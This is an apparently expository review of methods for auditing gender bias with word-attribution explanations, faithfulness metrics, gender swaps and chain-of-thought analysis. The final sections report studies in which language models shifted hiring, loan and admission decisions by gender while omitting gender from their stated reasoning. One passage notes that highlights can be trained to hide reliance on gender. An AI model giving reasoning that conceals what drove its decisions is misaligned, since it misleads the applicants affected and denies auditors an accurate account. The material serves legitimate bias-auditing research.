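Suppose the classifier is equally sure of both originals, with $p_F = p_M = 0.98$, and that $q = 0.9$. The female sentence scores $0.98 - 0.10 = 0.88$ and the male sentence scores $0.98 - 0.90 = 0.08$. One explanation looks excellent and the other nearly worthless, although both highlight exactly the right words. (Averaging over several cut-offs, as Dhaini and colleagues' software does, would change the two numbers but wouldn't make them equal.)

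The gap disappears only if $q$ is 0.5, and nothing in the training pushes it toward that value, because GECO-ALL contains no neutral sentences. A classifier could label every sentence in GECO-ALL correctly by detecting female words and predicting "male" whenever there are none, and its $q$ would then be close to 1.

Several of Dhaini and colleagues' results seem to come from such a default. A default belongs to the classifier, so it would push the scores of all explanation methods in the same direction, and it could change when the same model is trained again. The results for GPT-2 on GECO-SUBJ fit this well. With plain gradients, all five runs have a significant gap on both soft metrics. The standard deviation of $d$ across runs is almost 4, but the average is only about 0.3 in absolute value, so the direction must differ between runs. A default of "male" would also give women's sentences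 higher soft comprehensiveness and men's sentences higher soft sufficiency, and this pattern appears with and without pre-training.

Some of the gaps are also far too large to read naturally as differences in explanation quality. For FairBERTa on GECO-ALL, the average $d$ on the soft metrics has an absolute value between about 10 and 24 for all six methods, though $d$ varies enormously between runs. A default can easily produce such numbers. If women's scores cluster around 0.88 and men's around 0.08, with a spread of 0.05 within each gender, the absolute value of $d$ is 16.

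This remains a hypothesis, since Dhaini and colleagues don't report $q$. Anyone with their classifiers could measure it by deleting the gendered words from the test sentences and recording the predictions. If the hypothesis is right, most of the classifiers default to "male", and it is unclear why those trained only on balanced sentences would do so.

Research outside language has found the same weakness in deletion tests. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that label sequences of measurements, such as readings from electrical devices. To test an explanation, they replaced the values it marked as important with a neutral value such as zero. The scores differed between classes, and their analysis suggests that the classifiers had learned to associate the replacement value with one of the classes.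 Replacing values then hardly changes a prediction of that class, even when the explanation is good. *AttributionLab* (2023) shows that unfamiliar inputs also distort such tests on images, and according to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), the choice of replacement significantly affects a faithfulness score.

### Which metrics a default affects

The default can affect comprehensiveness and its soft version most, because they remove the words that a correct explanation highlights. Sufficiency keeps those words and removes the rest, so a correct explanation should get nearly the same low score for both genders. But in the example above, if both explanations wrongly highlight only neutral words, sufficiency is 0.88 for the woman's sentence and 0.08 for the man's. Lower is better, so the explanation for the man's sentence looks good even though it is just as wrong. The default can also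 affect sufficiency when the highlights are right, because few or no words remain at the strictest cut-offs. Soft sufficiency has a similar problem because it blanks out much of the text.

The default can still affect the Gini index and sparsity through the explanation method, even though neither measure involves deleting words from the text. SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for a baseline with the words missing, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls completeness. If the baseline also gets 0.9 for "male", the scores in the example must add up to 0.88 for the woman and 0.08 for the man. Suppose each sentence has seven words, and the five neutral words get a stray score of 0.01 each. The two gendered words then get 0.415 each in the woman's sentence and 0.015 each in the man's. The Gini index is 0.66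 for her explanation and 0.09 for his, so hers looks simple and his looks like noise.

Both explanations accurately describe this classifier, which needs strong evidence to predict "female" but hardly any to predict "male". Making the two explanations look alike would hide this difference.

The best evidence that the explanation method matters comes from RoBERTa-large on GECO, where LIME and SHAP almost always produced a gap in these two metrics and the gradient methods rarely did. Dhaini and colleagues are right that the model alone can't explain this contrast. But LIME and SHAP query the model on sentences with missing words, while a plain gradient uses only the original sentence, so the model's default answer when words are missing could also produce much of the contrast. Integrated gradients times input fits this explanation less well, because it also starts from a baseline but produced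 a gap in only 5 of its 20 runs.

The calculation does little to explain the gaps in sensitivity, which are frequent on GECO and could come from the classifier, the explanation method or both.

### A control without gender

A control experiment could show how many of these gaps are related to gender. Researchers would delete the gendered words from the GECO sentences, then insert "Tuesday" in one copy of each sentence and "Thursday" in the other, always in the same place. They would train BERT to tell the two apart and run the six explanation methods and seven metrics as before. If around 80% of the comparisons again showed a significant gap, the GECO result would be about two-label classifiers in general and have little to do with gender. If the share were much lower, the difference between the two shares would be a rough estimate of how much gender contributes. It would be better to test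 several word pairs, because the result might depend on the words chosen.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) already describes most of the technique. Researchers insert label-determining tokens into real text, confirm that the trained classifier relies on them, and check whether explanation methods rank them first.

A second study of measurement sequences comes closest to the control itself. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated eight artificial datasets of random noise with a pattern, such as a wave or a pulse, hidden in each sequence. The two classes had no social meaning and differed only in how strong or how long the pattern was. Because the team had placed the patterns, it could check directly whether explanations pointed to them.

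Explanation quality still differed between the classes. Scores based on the known location of the pattern were better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while scores based on replacing the highlighted values were better for the other class in six. The two kinds of score were only weakly related for individual sequences, with average correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

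So attribution methods can locate the evidence better for one class than for another even when there is no demographic difference between them, and deletion tests can favour the wrong class. The comparison with GECO is loose, because one class always had more signal here, whereas "she" and "he" are single words of similar length. Baer and colleagues also note that a classifier may rely on only part of a pattern, so a faithful explanation would score lower for leaving out the rest.

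GECO also allows a comparison of mass accuracy, which takes less computation because it requires no deletion. Both explanations in the example would get a perfect 1. Comparing mass accuracy between the female and male versions of each sentence would show whether a method points to the gendered words more reliably for one gender. The kitchen problem would remain, but a default answer would no longer affect the metric.

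### Preferences for certain words and positions

Explanation methods have biases of their own. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixes of full stops and commas, with random labels. No word or position carried any information about the label, so over a thousand test texts the top-scoring tokens should have been spread about evenly across positions and, allowing for frequency, across kinds of token.

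The team tested nearly the same six methods as Dhaini and colleagues on BERT and its successor ModernBERT, with ten training runs each. They measured how unevenly the top-scoring tokens were distributed, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1. The three datasets used different sets of tokens. With BERT, plain gradients scored 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 for position on the three datasets, while the averages over all six methods were 0.21, 0.31 and 0.30. On the dataset of full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text.

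The preferences depend on the model as well as the method. On the dataset where every token is a different punctuation mark, switching from BERT to ModernBERT cut the position preference of plain gradients from 0.44 to 0.05 but raised their preference for particular marks from 0.34 to 0.56. The preferences also varied between training runs of the same model.

Kamp and colleagues then checked whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency would identify plain gradients as the most biased method. They did not, because both metrics were close to zero for nearly every method, as deleting a token changes little when the classifier never learned the task. An audit based on these two metrics could therefore miss such a bias.

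A second experiment used real sentences and classifiers that had learned almost perfectly to detect statements about cause and effect. Each text contained three sentences, and the team included all six possible orders. Explanations of BERT tended to give the last sentence more weight, especially in texts with no causal statement. The cause is harder to identify here, because BERT may really have relied more on the last sentence.

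Kamp and colleagues didn't test gendered words, so their results don't show a gender gap. Position preferences can't directly explain the gaps on GECO, because "she" and "he" occupy the same place in each pair, but a preference for particular words could. For example, gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the word's embedding, so if the embedding of "she" contained larger numbers than that of "he", "she" could get a higher score even if the classifier responded equally to both. Position could also matter in ordinary text, where women's and men's biographies may mention gender at different points.

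### Differences in the data

GECO keeps the number of sentences and their wording the same for both genders, but real datasets rarely do. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated tables of data about two groups and changed one property at a time. For each, they compared how often LIME agreed with the model in the two groups. These are the largest gaps for a neural network:

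| Property of the data | Largest gap between groups |
| --- | --- |
| The same facts predict a different outcome for each group | 27.6 points |
| The training data miss part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| One group is much smaller in the training data | 1.6 points |
| A relevant variable is missing | 1.6 points |

The first property, concept shift, matters by far the most. For example, an extra working hour might raise men's incomes more than women's. Gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear formula can approximate a nearly linear model well for everyone. Mhasawade and colleagues also found smaller gaps when the model had access to group membership and the outcome depended on it. This complicates the common advice to leave gender out of a model.

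Collecting equal numbers of women and men isn't enough to close the gap. Mhasawade and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of each, using real income data in which they had detected a concept shift between the genders. LIME's accuracy still differed between women and men by 6.7 points in one version of the network and 7.8 in another, depending on whether the network had access to gender.

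Their figures cover only LIME on tabular data, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to language models. Concept shift could still matter for two of Dhaini and colleagues' datasets. It is as extreme as possible in the Stereotypes dataset, where the same sentence gets opposite labels depending on whether it is about a woman or a man. In COMPAS, the number of previous offences may predict reoffending differently for women and men, which could produce a gap even if the explanation method treats every input alike.

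## Can word highlights show that a model relied on gender?

Word highlights can often identify individual predictions that depend on gender, as long as the text contains a gendered word such as "she" and the auditor chooses a suitable scoring method. They are poor at showing which of several models is fairest, and they can miss a model's reliance on gender entirely when the clues to gender are in ordinary wording.

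### An early warning from biographies

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One classifier was a neural network with an attention mechanism, which gives every word a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the words. People often use attention weights as highlights because the network already computes them to make its prediction.

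De-Arteaga and colleagues trained each classifier twice, once on complete biographies and once on "scrubbed" ones without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mr". They then ran both versions of the neural network on biographies that included "she". The version trained on scrubbed biographies gave the word much more attention than the other version did. They attributed this to the embeddings, which came from a much larger body of web text, so the network could respond to "she" even though the word was in none of its training biographies.

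So removing gendered words from the training data doesn't stop a model from responding to them. But an attention weight is weak evidence of how much a word matters. It doesn't show whether the word made a prediction more or less likely, and in this network the numbers for "she" also include information about the words around it. A gender swap gives stronger evidence. When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns and titles and removed the first names, the neural network trained on complete biographies changed its predicted occupation for 4.6% of people. A simpler classifier, which averages the embeddings of all the words, changed its prediction for 12.2%.

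### Comparing highlights with a gender swap

Wang and colleagues tested far more methods and checked them against swaps. They studied hate speech detection, in which a model labels an online comment "toxic" or "non-toxic", using comments from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They trained BERT and RoBERTa for the task and prompted three generative models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), to answer yes or no. The study covers race, religion and gender. It excludes comments that refer to a group with a slur, because a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

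For each comment, the team calculated two numbers. Sensitive-token reliance is the attribution score of the words that signal a group, such as "she" or "women". If a comment contains several of them, the one with the largest absolute score counts:

$$\text{reliance}(x,c) = a^c_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{g_1,\dots,g_m\}} |a^c_j|$$

Here $a^c_j$ is the score of token $j$ for the label $c$, and $g_1,\dots,g_m$ are the positions of the tokens that signal the group. If "woman" scores +0.04 and "her" scores −0.10, the reliance is −0.10.

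Individual unfairness measures how much the prediction changes after a swap:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left| f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G \setminus \{g\}|} \sum_{g' \in G \setminus \{g\}} f_{\hat y}\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \right|$$

$f_{\hat y}(x)$ is the probability of the label that the model chose, $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group in the original comment, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten for group $g'$. With only two genders, the average has one term, so individual unfairness is the absolute difference between the probabilities for the original and the swapped comment.

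The two numbers can disagree, as these invented comments show. The reliance comes from occlusion, which deletes the word "women".

| Comment | Probability of "toxic" | Without "women" | With "men" instead | Reliance | Individual unfairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women are terrible bosses | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.20 |
| Women are idiots | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | 0 |

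The first comment gets a higher probability because it is about women. In the second, the classifier needs a target to recognise an insult, but "men" would serve as well as "women". Both comments would have the same highlight on "women", so a highlight alone doesn't prove unequal treatment. Highlights are useful for finding bias only if reliance on a gender word usually coincides with individual unfairness.

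### Which methods find the biased predictions

Wang and colleagues measured this with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 or −1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. They calculated it for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. The best methods generally did well for both gender and race, and their correlations were mostly significant in all, or all but one, of these combinations. The paper reports the gender results only in charts, so the table gives the exact figures for race on Civil Comments. The last column shows the comprehensiveness of the BERT explanations, in percentage points.

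| Scoring method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
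| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.89 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.44 |
| SHAP (sampled) | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 |

(DecompX traces each word's contribution through the layers of the model. The full study has 16 variants, of which each model received 15.)

Occlusion works best for BERT. The L2 versions of the gradient methods work best for Qwen3-4B, but the correlations for that model are modest. Reliance accounts for 44% of the variation in individual unfairness at a correlation of 0.66, and only 10% at 0.32. SHAP, probably the method auditors use most often, is nearly useless here on Qwen3-4B.

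An auditor doesn't need a complete list of gendered words. When Wang and colleagues repeated the gender test with scores for only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her"), but still measured unfairness with the full list of 222 words per gender, detection was almost as good. They found a similar pattern when models judged the sentiment, instead of the toxicity, of 1,000 tweets that mentioned women or men.

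### Why the mean hides what the L2 norm shows

The mean and the L2 norm can give very different scores for the same gradients. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the gradients for "she" are +3 and −3. Their mean is 0, so "she" appears not to matter. Their L2 norm is $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2}$, or about 4.2, which correctly shows that the output is sensitive to the word.

A mean can also be misleading when it doesn't cancel to zero. The mean of the plain gradients estimates the effect of raising every number in the embedding of "she" by the same small amount, which is unrelated to replacing "she" with "he". Gradient times input at least estimates the effect of removing the word, which may be why its mean does better than the plain gradient's (0.30 against 0.06 on BERT).

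Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a mean-based score has to show whether a word pushed the model towards the label or away from it, while individual unfairness measures only the size of the change. Suppose "she" scores +0.3, 0 and −0.3 in three comments, and a swap changes the probability by 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The scores are perfectly accurate, but their correlation with individual unfairness is 0. Without the minus sign, it would be 1. Ordinary occlusion keeps the sign and still does well, presumably because a gendered word usually pushes the model in the same direction within one group and one label.

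### Faithful explanations can be bad at finding bias

Going by Wang and colleagues' figures, it would be a mistake to look for bias with the most faithful method. On BERT, DecompX has by far the best comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, but only a middling correlation with unfairness. Absolute occlusion has the best correlation, even though its comprehensiveness is almost the worst.

That last result makes sense because absolute occlusion ranks a word highly even if the word made the predicted label less likely. Deleting such a word raises the label's probability, which lowers the explanation's comprehensiveness score. But a word's influence in either direction matters for finding bias.

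Wang and colleagues give two more general reasons. Faithfulness tests cover all the words in a text, but reliance on sensitive tokens involves only a few, so a method can be wrong about "she" even if it is right about every other word. The tests also delete words instead of swapping them, and deleting a word can have a large effect even when swapping it has none, as with the comment "Women are idiots".

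### Reliance on gender, or just uncertainty?

Part of the correlation may have little to do with gender. When a model gives its answer a probability of 99%, its gradients are small throughout the text and a gender swap hardly changes the result. Near 50%, almost any change to the text has a larger effect, because the usual formula for converting a classifier's internal score into a probability is steeper there. The same small change in that score moves the probability about 25 times as far at 50% as at 99%. A strong highlight on "she" might therefore only reflect a probability near 50%, and "boss" or "Tuesday" might be highlighted just as strongly.

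This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that they got better results without normalising the scores, a step that removes differences in overall size between texts. A direct check would be to correlate individual unfairness with the scores of random neutral words, or with the model's confidence. If those correlations were nearly as high, the method would still find predictions that a gender swap might change, but the highlight on "she" would be weak evidence that the model relied on gender.

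### Asking a language model to judge

An auditor could skip the attribution scores and ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B made about comments mentioning race. The judges were Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. In one version, the judge answered yes or no when asked whether bias or stereotypes had influenced the prediction. In another, it listed the five words that had mattered most, and the researchers counted the prediction as biased if the list included a word for a racial group. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores.

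The unfairness figures below are in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of total individual unfairness found in the flagged predictions.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
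| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |
| Gradient, L2 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |

When Qwen3-4B judged its own answers directly, the few predictions it flagged were fairer than the rest. The lists of five words are the most comparable to the gradient scores, since both methods flag about half of the predictions, and the gradient scores are clearly better at identifying unfair predictions. GPT-OSS-120B's yes-or-no judgments are harder to compare because the model flagged only a tenth of the predictions. These were nearly as unfair on average as the half flagged using gradient scores.

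The gradient result is also consistent with the concern about uncertainty, because the unflagged half has almost no individual unfairness, as we would expect if the model was sure of most of those predictions. Both judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

### Choosing the fairest model

Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could use highlights to choose, from several versions of a classifier, the one that depends least on gender. For BERT and RoBERTa, they compared the original model with six versions they had tried to make fairer. For each generative model, they compared four prompts. They ranked the candidates by average absolute reliance on gendered words in 500 comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on a separate test set. As a baseline, they ranked the candidates by individual unfairness on the same 500 comments.

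No explanation method consistently matched the baseline. Occlusion sometimes worked well, such as for gender with Qwen3-4B, but the baseline ranked the prompts for the generative models perfectly. With four candidates, a random order would be right once in 24 attempts. Highlights were also worse than the baseline at picking the fairest candidate.

Wang and colleagues suggest that attempts to make a model fairer also change how its attribution scores behave. If so, the scores of two models have no common scale. For example, "she" might have an average gradient length of 4 in one model and 2 in another. If the first model's gradients are twice as long for every word, this difference doesn't show which model depends more on gender. The problem is smaller within a single model, which would explain why highlights can be used to find biased predictions but not to rank models.

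The seven candidate versions of BERT also had very similar levels of gender bias. Their average individual unfairness ranged only from 0.42 to 0.98 percentage points, so the ranking depended on tiny differences.

Word highlights take more computation than a gender swap and offer little in return for showing that a model relied on gender. A gender swap takes one extra run of the model per comment, while occlusion takes one run per word, or about 4.2 seconds per comment for Qwen3-4B on a high-end processor.

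Neither highlights nor swaps could predict differences in error rates between groups. Swapping gender changed the original BERT's probabilities by only 0.66 points on average, but the share of toxic comments it missed differed by 12 points between those about women and those about men. The two groups contained different comments, which may have involved different kinds of abuse, and swapping a pronoun doesn't measure the effect of those differences.

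### Using highlights in training

Highlights did better as a training tool. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors in labelling comments, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average reliance on the sensitive tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can lower the total by labelling comments correctly or by relying less on words such as "she". The team chose $\alpha$ to balance accuracy and fairness on held-out comments. They judged the results by swaps and error rates instead of highlights, so a model couldn't succeed just by making the highlights disappear.

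Most of the penalties reduced the gender gaps in accuracy and in missed toxic comments, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. One penalty, on the absolute size of the gradients, increased accuracy and reduced individual unfairness.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues combined a penalty on gradient times input with changes to the training data. The L1 version of the penalty adds up the absolute values of the products, and the L2 version uses their L2 norm. The table shows average individual unfairness for gender, in percentage points. Its first row and first column come from the differences they report.

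| Training data | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | not given | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Balanced by gender | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.31 |
| Balanced by gender and label | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| With gender-swapped copies added | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.37 |

Every combination scores better than either of its methods alone. With the L1 penalty and swapped copies, changing the gender in a comment moves the probability by about a thousandth of a percentage point. But a broken classifier that gives every comment the same probability would show no change at all. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these combinations, so their accuracy needs to be checked before anyone relies on the near-zero results.

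After such training, low scores for "she" are no longer good evidence of fairness, because the training was designed to lower them. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether highlights could still reveal biased predictions in versions of BERT they had trained to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most of the L2 scores worked about as well as before. Attention became much less useful, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Auditing a model is safer with a method that was not used in its training. Developers can also deliberately train a model so that its highlights hide a reliance on gender.

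### Gender without gendered words

All of these tests start from a list of words that signal gender. If someone deletes those words, sensitive-token reliance and the gender swap cannot be applied, but the remaining text may still reveal gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from scrubbed biographies, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. A classifier based only on which words appeared was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Those five words could also be deleted, but so many words correlate slightly with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it infeasible to delete them all.

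Their occupation classifier also gave "women" more attention after training on scrubbed biographies. They conclude that it was using the word as a stand-in for the missing pronouns. Some of the increase may occur only because attention weights add up to 1, so the share that went to pronouns has to move to other words. "Women" can also describe someone's work, as in the biography of a doctor who specialises in women's health, and the highlight looks the same whether the classifier uses the word as a sign of the person's gender or of their work.

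Gender can be easier to recover when a language model writes the text. Elass and colleagues at Bocconi University registered a plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), to have language models write and screen résumés after being told that the job seeker was a woman, a man, or neither. *PNAS* published the study in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random. A classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81% accuracy after direct references to gender were removed. Occupation couldn't have revealed the gender, since women and men were equally likely to be assigned to each one. More specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the text, probably because they left the models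 less to invent.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026) found the same problem in German. They combined 30 real but anonymous job-seeker profiles with 40 names, and had five models write a résumé for each combination. They then deleted the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". Simple classifiers could still reliably tell the résumés written for female names from those written for male names.

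The signal came from the choice between neutral words with the same meaning. For example, a model might prefer "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a skilled worker, in women's résumés and "Fachmann" in men's. The procedure would change "Fachmann" to "Fach-mann/-frau" but leave "Fachkraft" alone. Both words would then be neutral, but which one appears would still indicate the person's gender.

Highlights are badly suited to showing a gender signal that is spread across many words. Suppose 30 ordinary words in a résumé each lower the applicant's chance of an interview by one percentage point, and all 30 are more common in résumés written for women. Together they lower the chance by 30 points, but the highlighting would show only faint marks on 30 words that no reader associates with gender, and perhaps one strong mark on "Python".

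An accuracy of 81% shows that the résumés contain information about gender, but a screening model may not use it. To find out, an auditor could adapt Leininger and colleagues' design by generating many résumés from the same profile under female and male names, removing the names, and comparing the screening model's scores. Because the profile's qualifications are identical, a consistent gap would have to come from differences in what the writing model wrote for female and male names.

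The auditor should also look at each occupation separately. Commenting on the *PNAS* study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), AI professor Carlos Carrasco Farré notes that the average gap in screening scores was almost zero because the models penalised women in male-dominated occupations and men in female-dominated ones. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 points lower. Averaging attribution scores can hide bias in the same way. If "she" lowers a mechanic's score and raises a nurse's, the two effects cancel in the average unless the auditor uses absolute values.

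Word highlights are also harder to use with newer models that reason before they answer. Wang and colleagues left these models out because the attribution scores went mainly to the reasoning steps instead of the comment. A pronoun could shape the reasoning and then receive almost no score for the answer. The auditor would have to look for gender in the reasoning, which may not mention gender even when it changed the outcome.

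## Do models say so when gender changed their decision?

Language models that screen job, loan and university applications rarely give gender as a reason in their chain of thought, even when it changed their decision. Changing the applicant's gender alters a small share of these decisions, mostly in women's favour. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues had already shown the general problem in 2023, when they found that a hint in the prompt can sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

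### A test for reasons that models leave out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They define an unverbalized bias as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but is rarely cited as a justification in its reasoning. Such a bias is not necessarily unjust. A lender might have good reasons to prefer a carefully written application, for example, so users of the method have to judge whether each bias is unjust.

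The study tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Each model reasoned about each application and then accepted or rejected it.

The search starts with another language model, OpenAI's o3, which reads 30 applications per task and proposes factors that might sway a prejudiced reader. It doesn't see the tested models' answers. A second model writes two versions of each application that should differ only in the proposed factor. For gender, it changed "Allison Kelly (She/her)" to "Allen Kelly (He/him)" and left the rest of the résumé unchanged. A third model checks a sample of the pairs for other differences, and this check eliminated 42% of the factors. For instance, pairs meant to differ only in résumé length also differed in the achievements listed.

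The tested model then decides on both versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which its decision flips. Suppose that 1,000 résumés each have a woman's and a man's version. The model treats both versions alike in 910 cases, accepts only the woman in 65 and accepts only the man in 25. McNemar's test ignores the 910, because they contain no evidence of a preference. If gender made no difference, the other 90 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With $b$ flips in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test calculates:

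$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(65-25)^2}{90} \approx 17.8$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 40,000 times. The effect size is the difference in acceptance rates, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test uses the pairing, unlike the Mann-Whitney test that Dhaini and colleagues used on GECO. Arcuschin and colleagues also corrected for testing dozens of factors per model, so the p-value threshold for a single factor was between 0.0003 and 0.0016.

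In the last step, GPT-5-mini judges whether the tested model's reasoning on the flipped pairs cites the factor as a justification. If it does so in more than 30% of these pairs, the factor doesn't count as unverbalized. The procedure also discards any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications.

### A small advantage for women

In hiring, five of the seven models had an unverbalized gender bias. The effects, shown in the table in percentage points, all favoured women. A range means that several versions of the gender test, such as changing the pronouns or the first name, produced a result.

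| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 2.1 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 2.7 to 2.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 2.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.1 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | – | – |

Gender may have had an effect even where there is a dash. The model may have cited gender too often for the factor to count, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

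One pair in the admissions task describes a student with perfect grades, a mediocre SAT score of 1130 and a lawn care business. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor on the grounds that the SAT score was a "significant hurdle". It admitted Christina Taylor, who had the same record, with the explanation that her business was impressive and the score might not reflect her potential. Neither explanation gives gender as a reason, and each would look reasonable on its own.

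An omission like this doesn't have to make the rest of the reasoning false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Perhaps the pronoun changed how much weight the model gave to the SAT score, and the score then decided the case. The explanation would be accurate about the last step but would leave out the pronoun's effect, which Christopher needs to know about to contest the decision.

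In hiring, the effects for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are significant under McNemar's test, even though their 95% confidence intervals include zero. The intervals are probably too wide because their formula treats the two versions of each application as unrelated.

The sizes of the effects are less certain. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new pairs for Gemma 3 12B with three different random seeds, one version of the gender test gave effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. Some of the edits were also odd, such as changing "Neil" to "Neila" or adding phrases like "male Director of Information Technology" to résumés. A model might mark an applicant down because that phrase is strange, not because the applicant is a man.

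### How often should a model mention gender?

A model that cites gender in 29% of flipped pairs would count as "unverbalized", which may seem far too lenient. But a model shouldn't be expected to cite gender in every flipped pair, because gender doesn't cause every flip. The models generate their answers with some randomness, so the same application can succeed once and fail the next time.

The paper's figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash on admissions allow a rough estimate that isn't in the paper. An effect of 4.3 points over 1,290 pairs means that about 55 more pairs flipped in women's favour than in men's. For that difference to give the reported p-value of 0.00012, roughly 200 pairs must have flipped in total. If gender caused only the surplus of 55, a model that always disclosed gender's influence would cite it in about a quarter of the flipped pairs. That is below the 30% threshold, so the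 model would still be listed as having an unverbalized bias.

Gemini cited gender in 10.9% of cases, so it probably left gender out of its explanations for many decisions that depended on it. Gender may also have caused more flips than the surplus, since it could help some men, and in that case the shortfall is larger. But the low citation rate has to be compared with the number of flips that gender caused, and the fixed threshold doesn't make that comparison.

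Moving the threshold a little would change few results, because only 8% of the factors with flipped decisions had a citation rate between 20% and 40%. Most were well below or well above that range.

The results also depend on how well GPT-5-mini recognises a citation. Two of the researchers labelled 100 samples by hand, and GPT-5-mini agreed with their consensus on 84. It more often reported a citation the researchers didn't see than missed one they did, so the search probably misses some unverbalized biases. The team also tested the search by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

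### What models are open about

Models cite most of the factors that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. For Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring, 65 of the 90 factors were excluded because the model cited them in its reasoning, 19 had no significant effect, and 6 remained. The cited factors can have much larger effects than gender. In one hiring test, living near the job raised an applicant's chances by 20 points, and the model always mentioned it in its reasoning. Its explanation is faithful on this point, and also plausible, because a recruiter can defend a preference for local candidates.

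Models also differ in how often they cite gender. On admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 20% to 33% of flipped cases, depending on the version of the test, compared with 5% to 12% for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. We can't conclude from this that Grok discloses what changed its decisions, because the procedure drops an often-cited factor before testing whether it has an effect.

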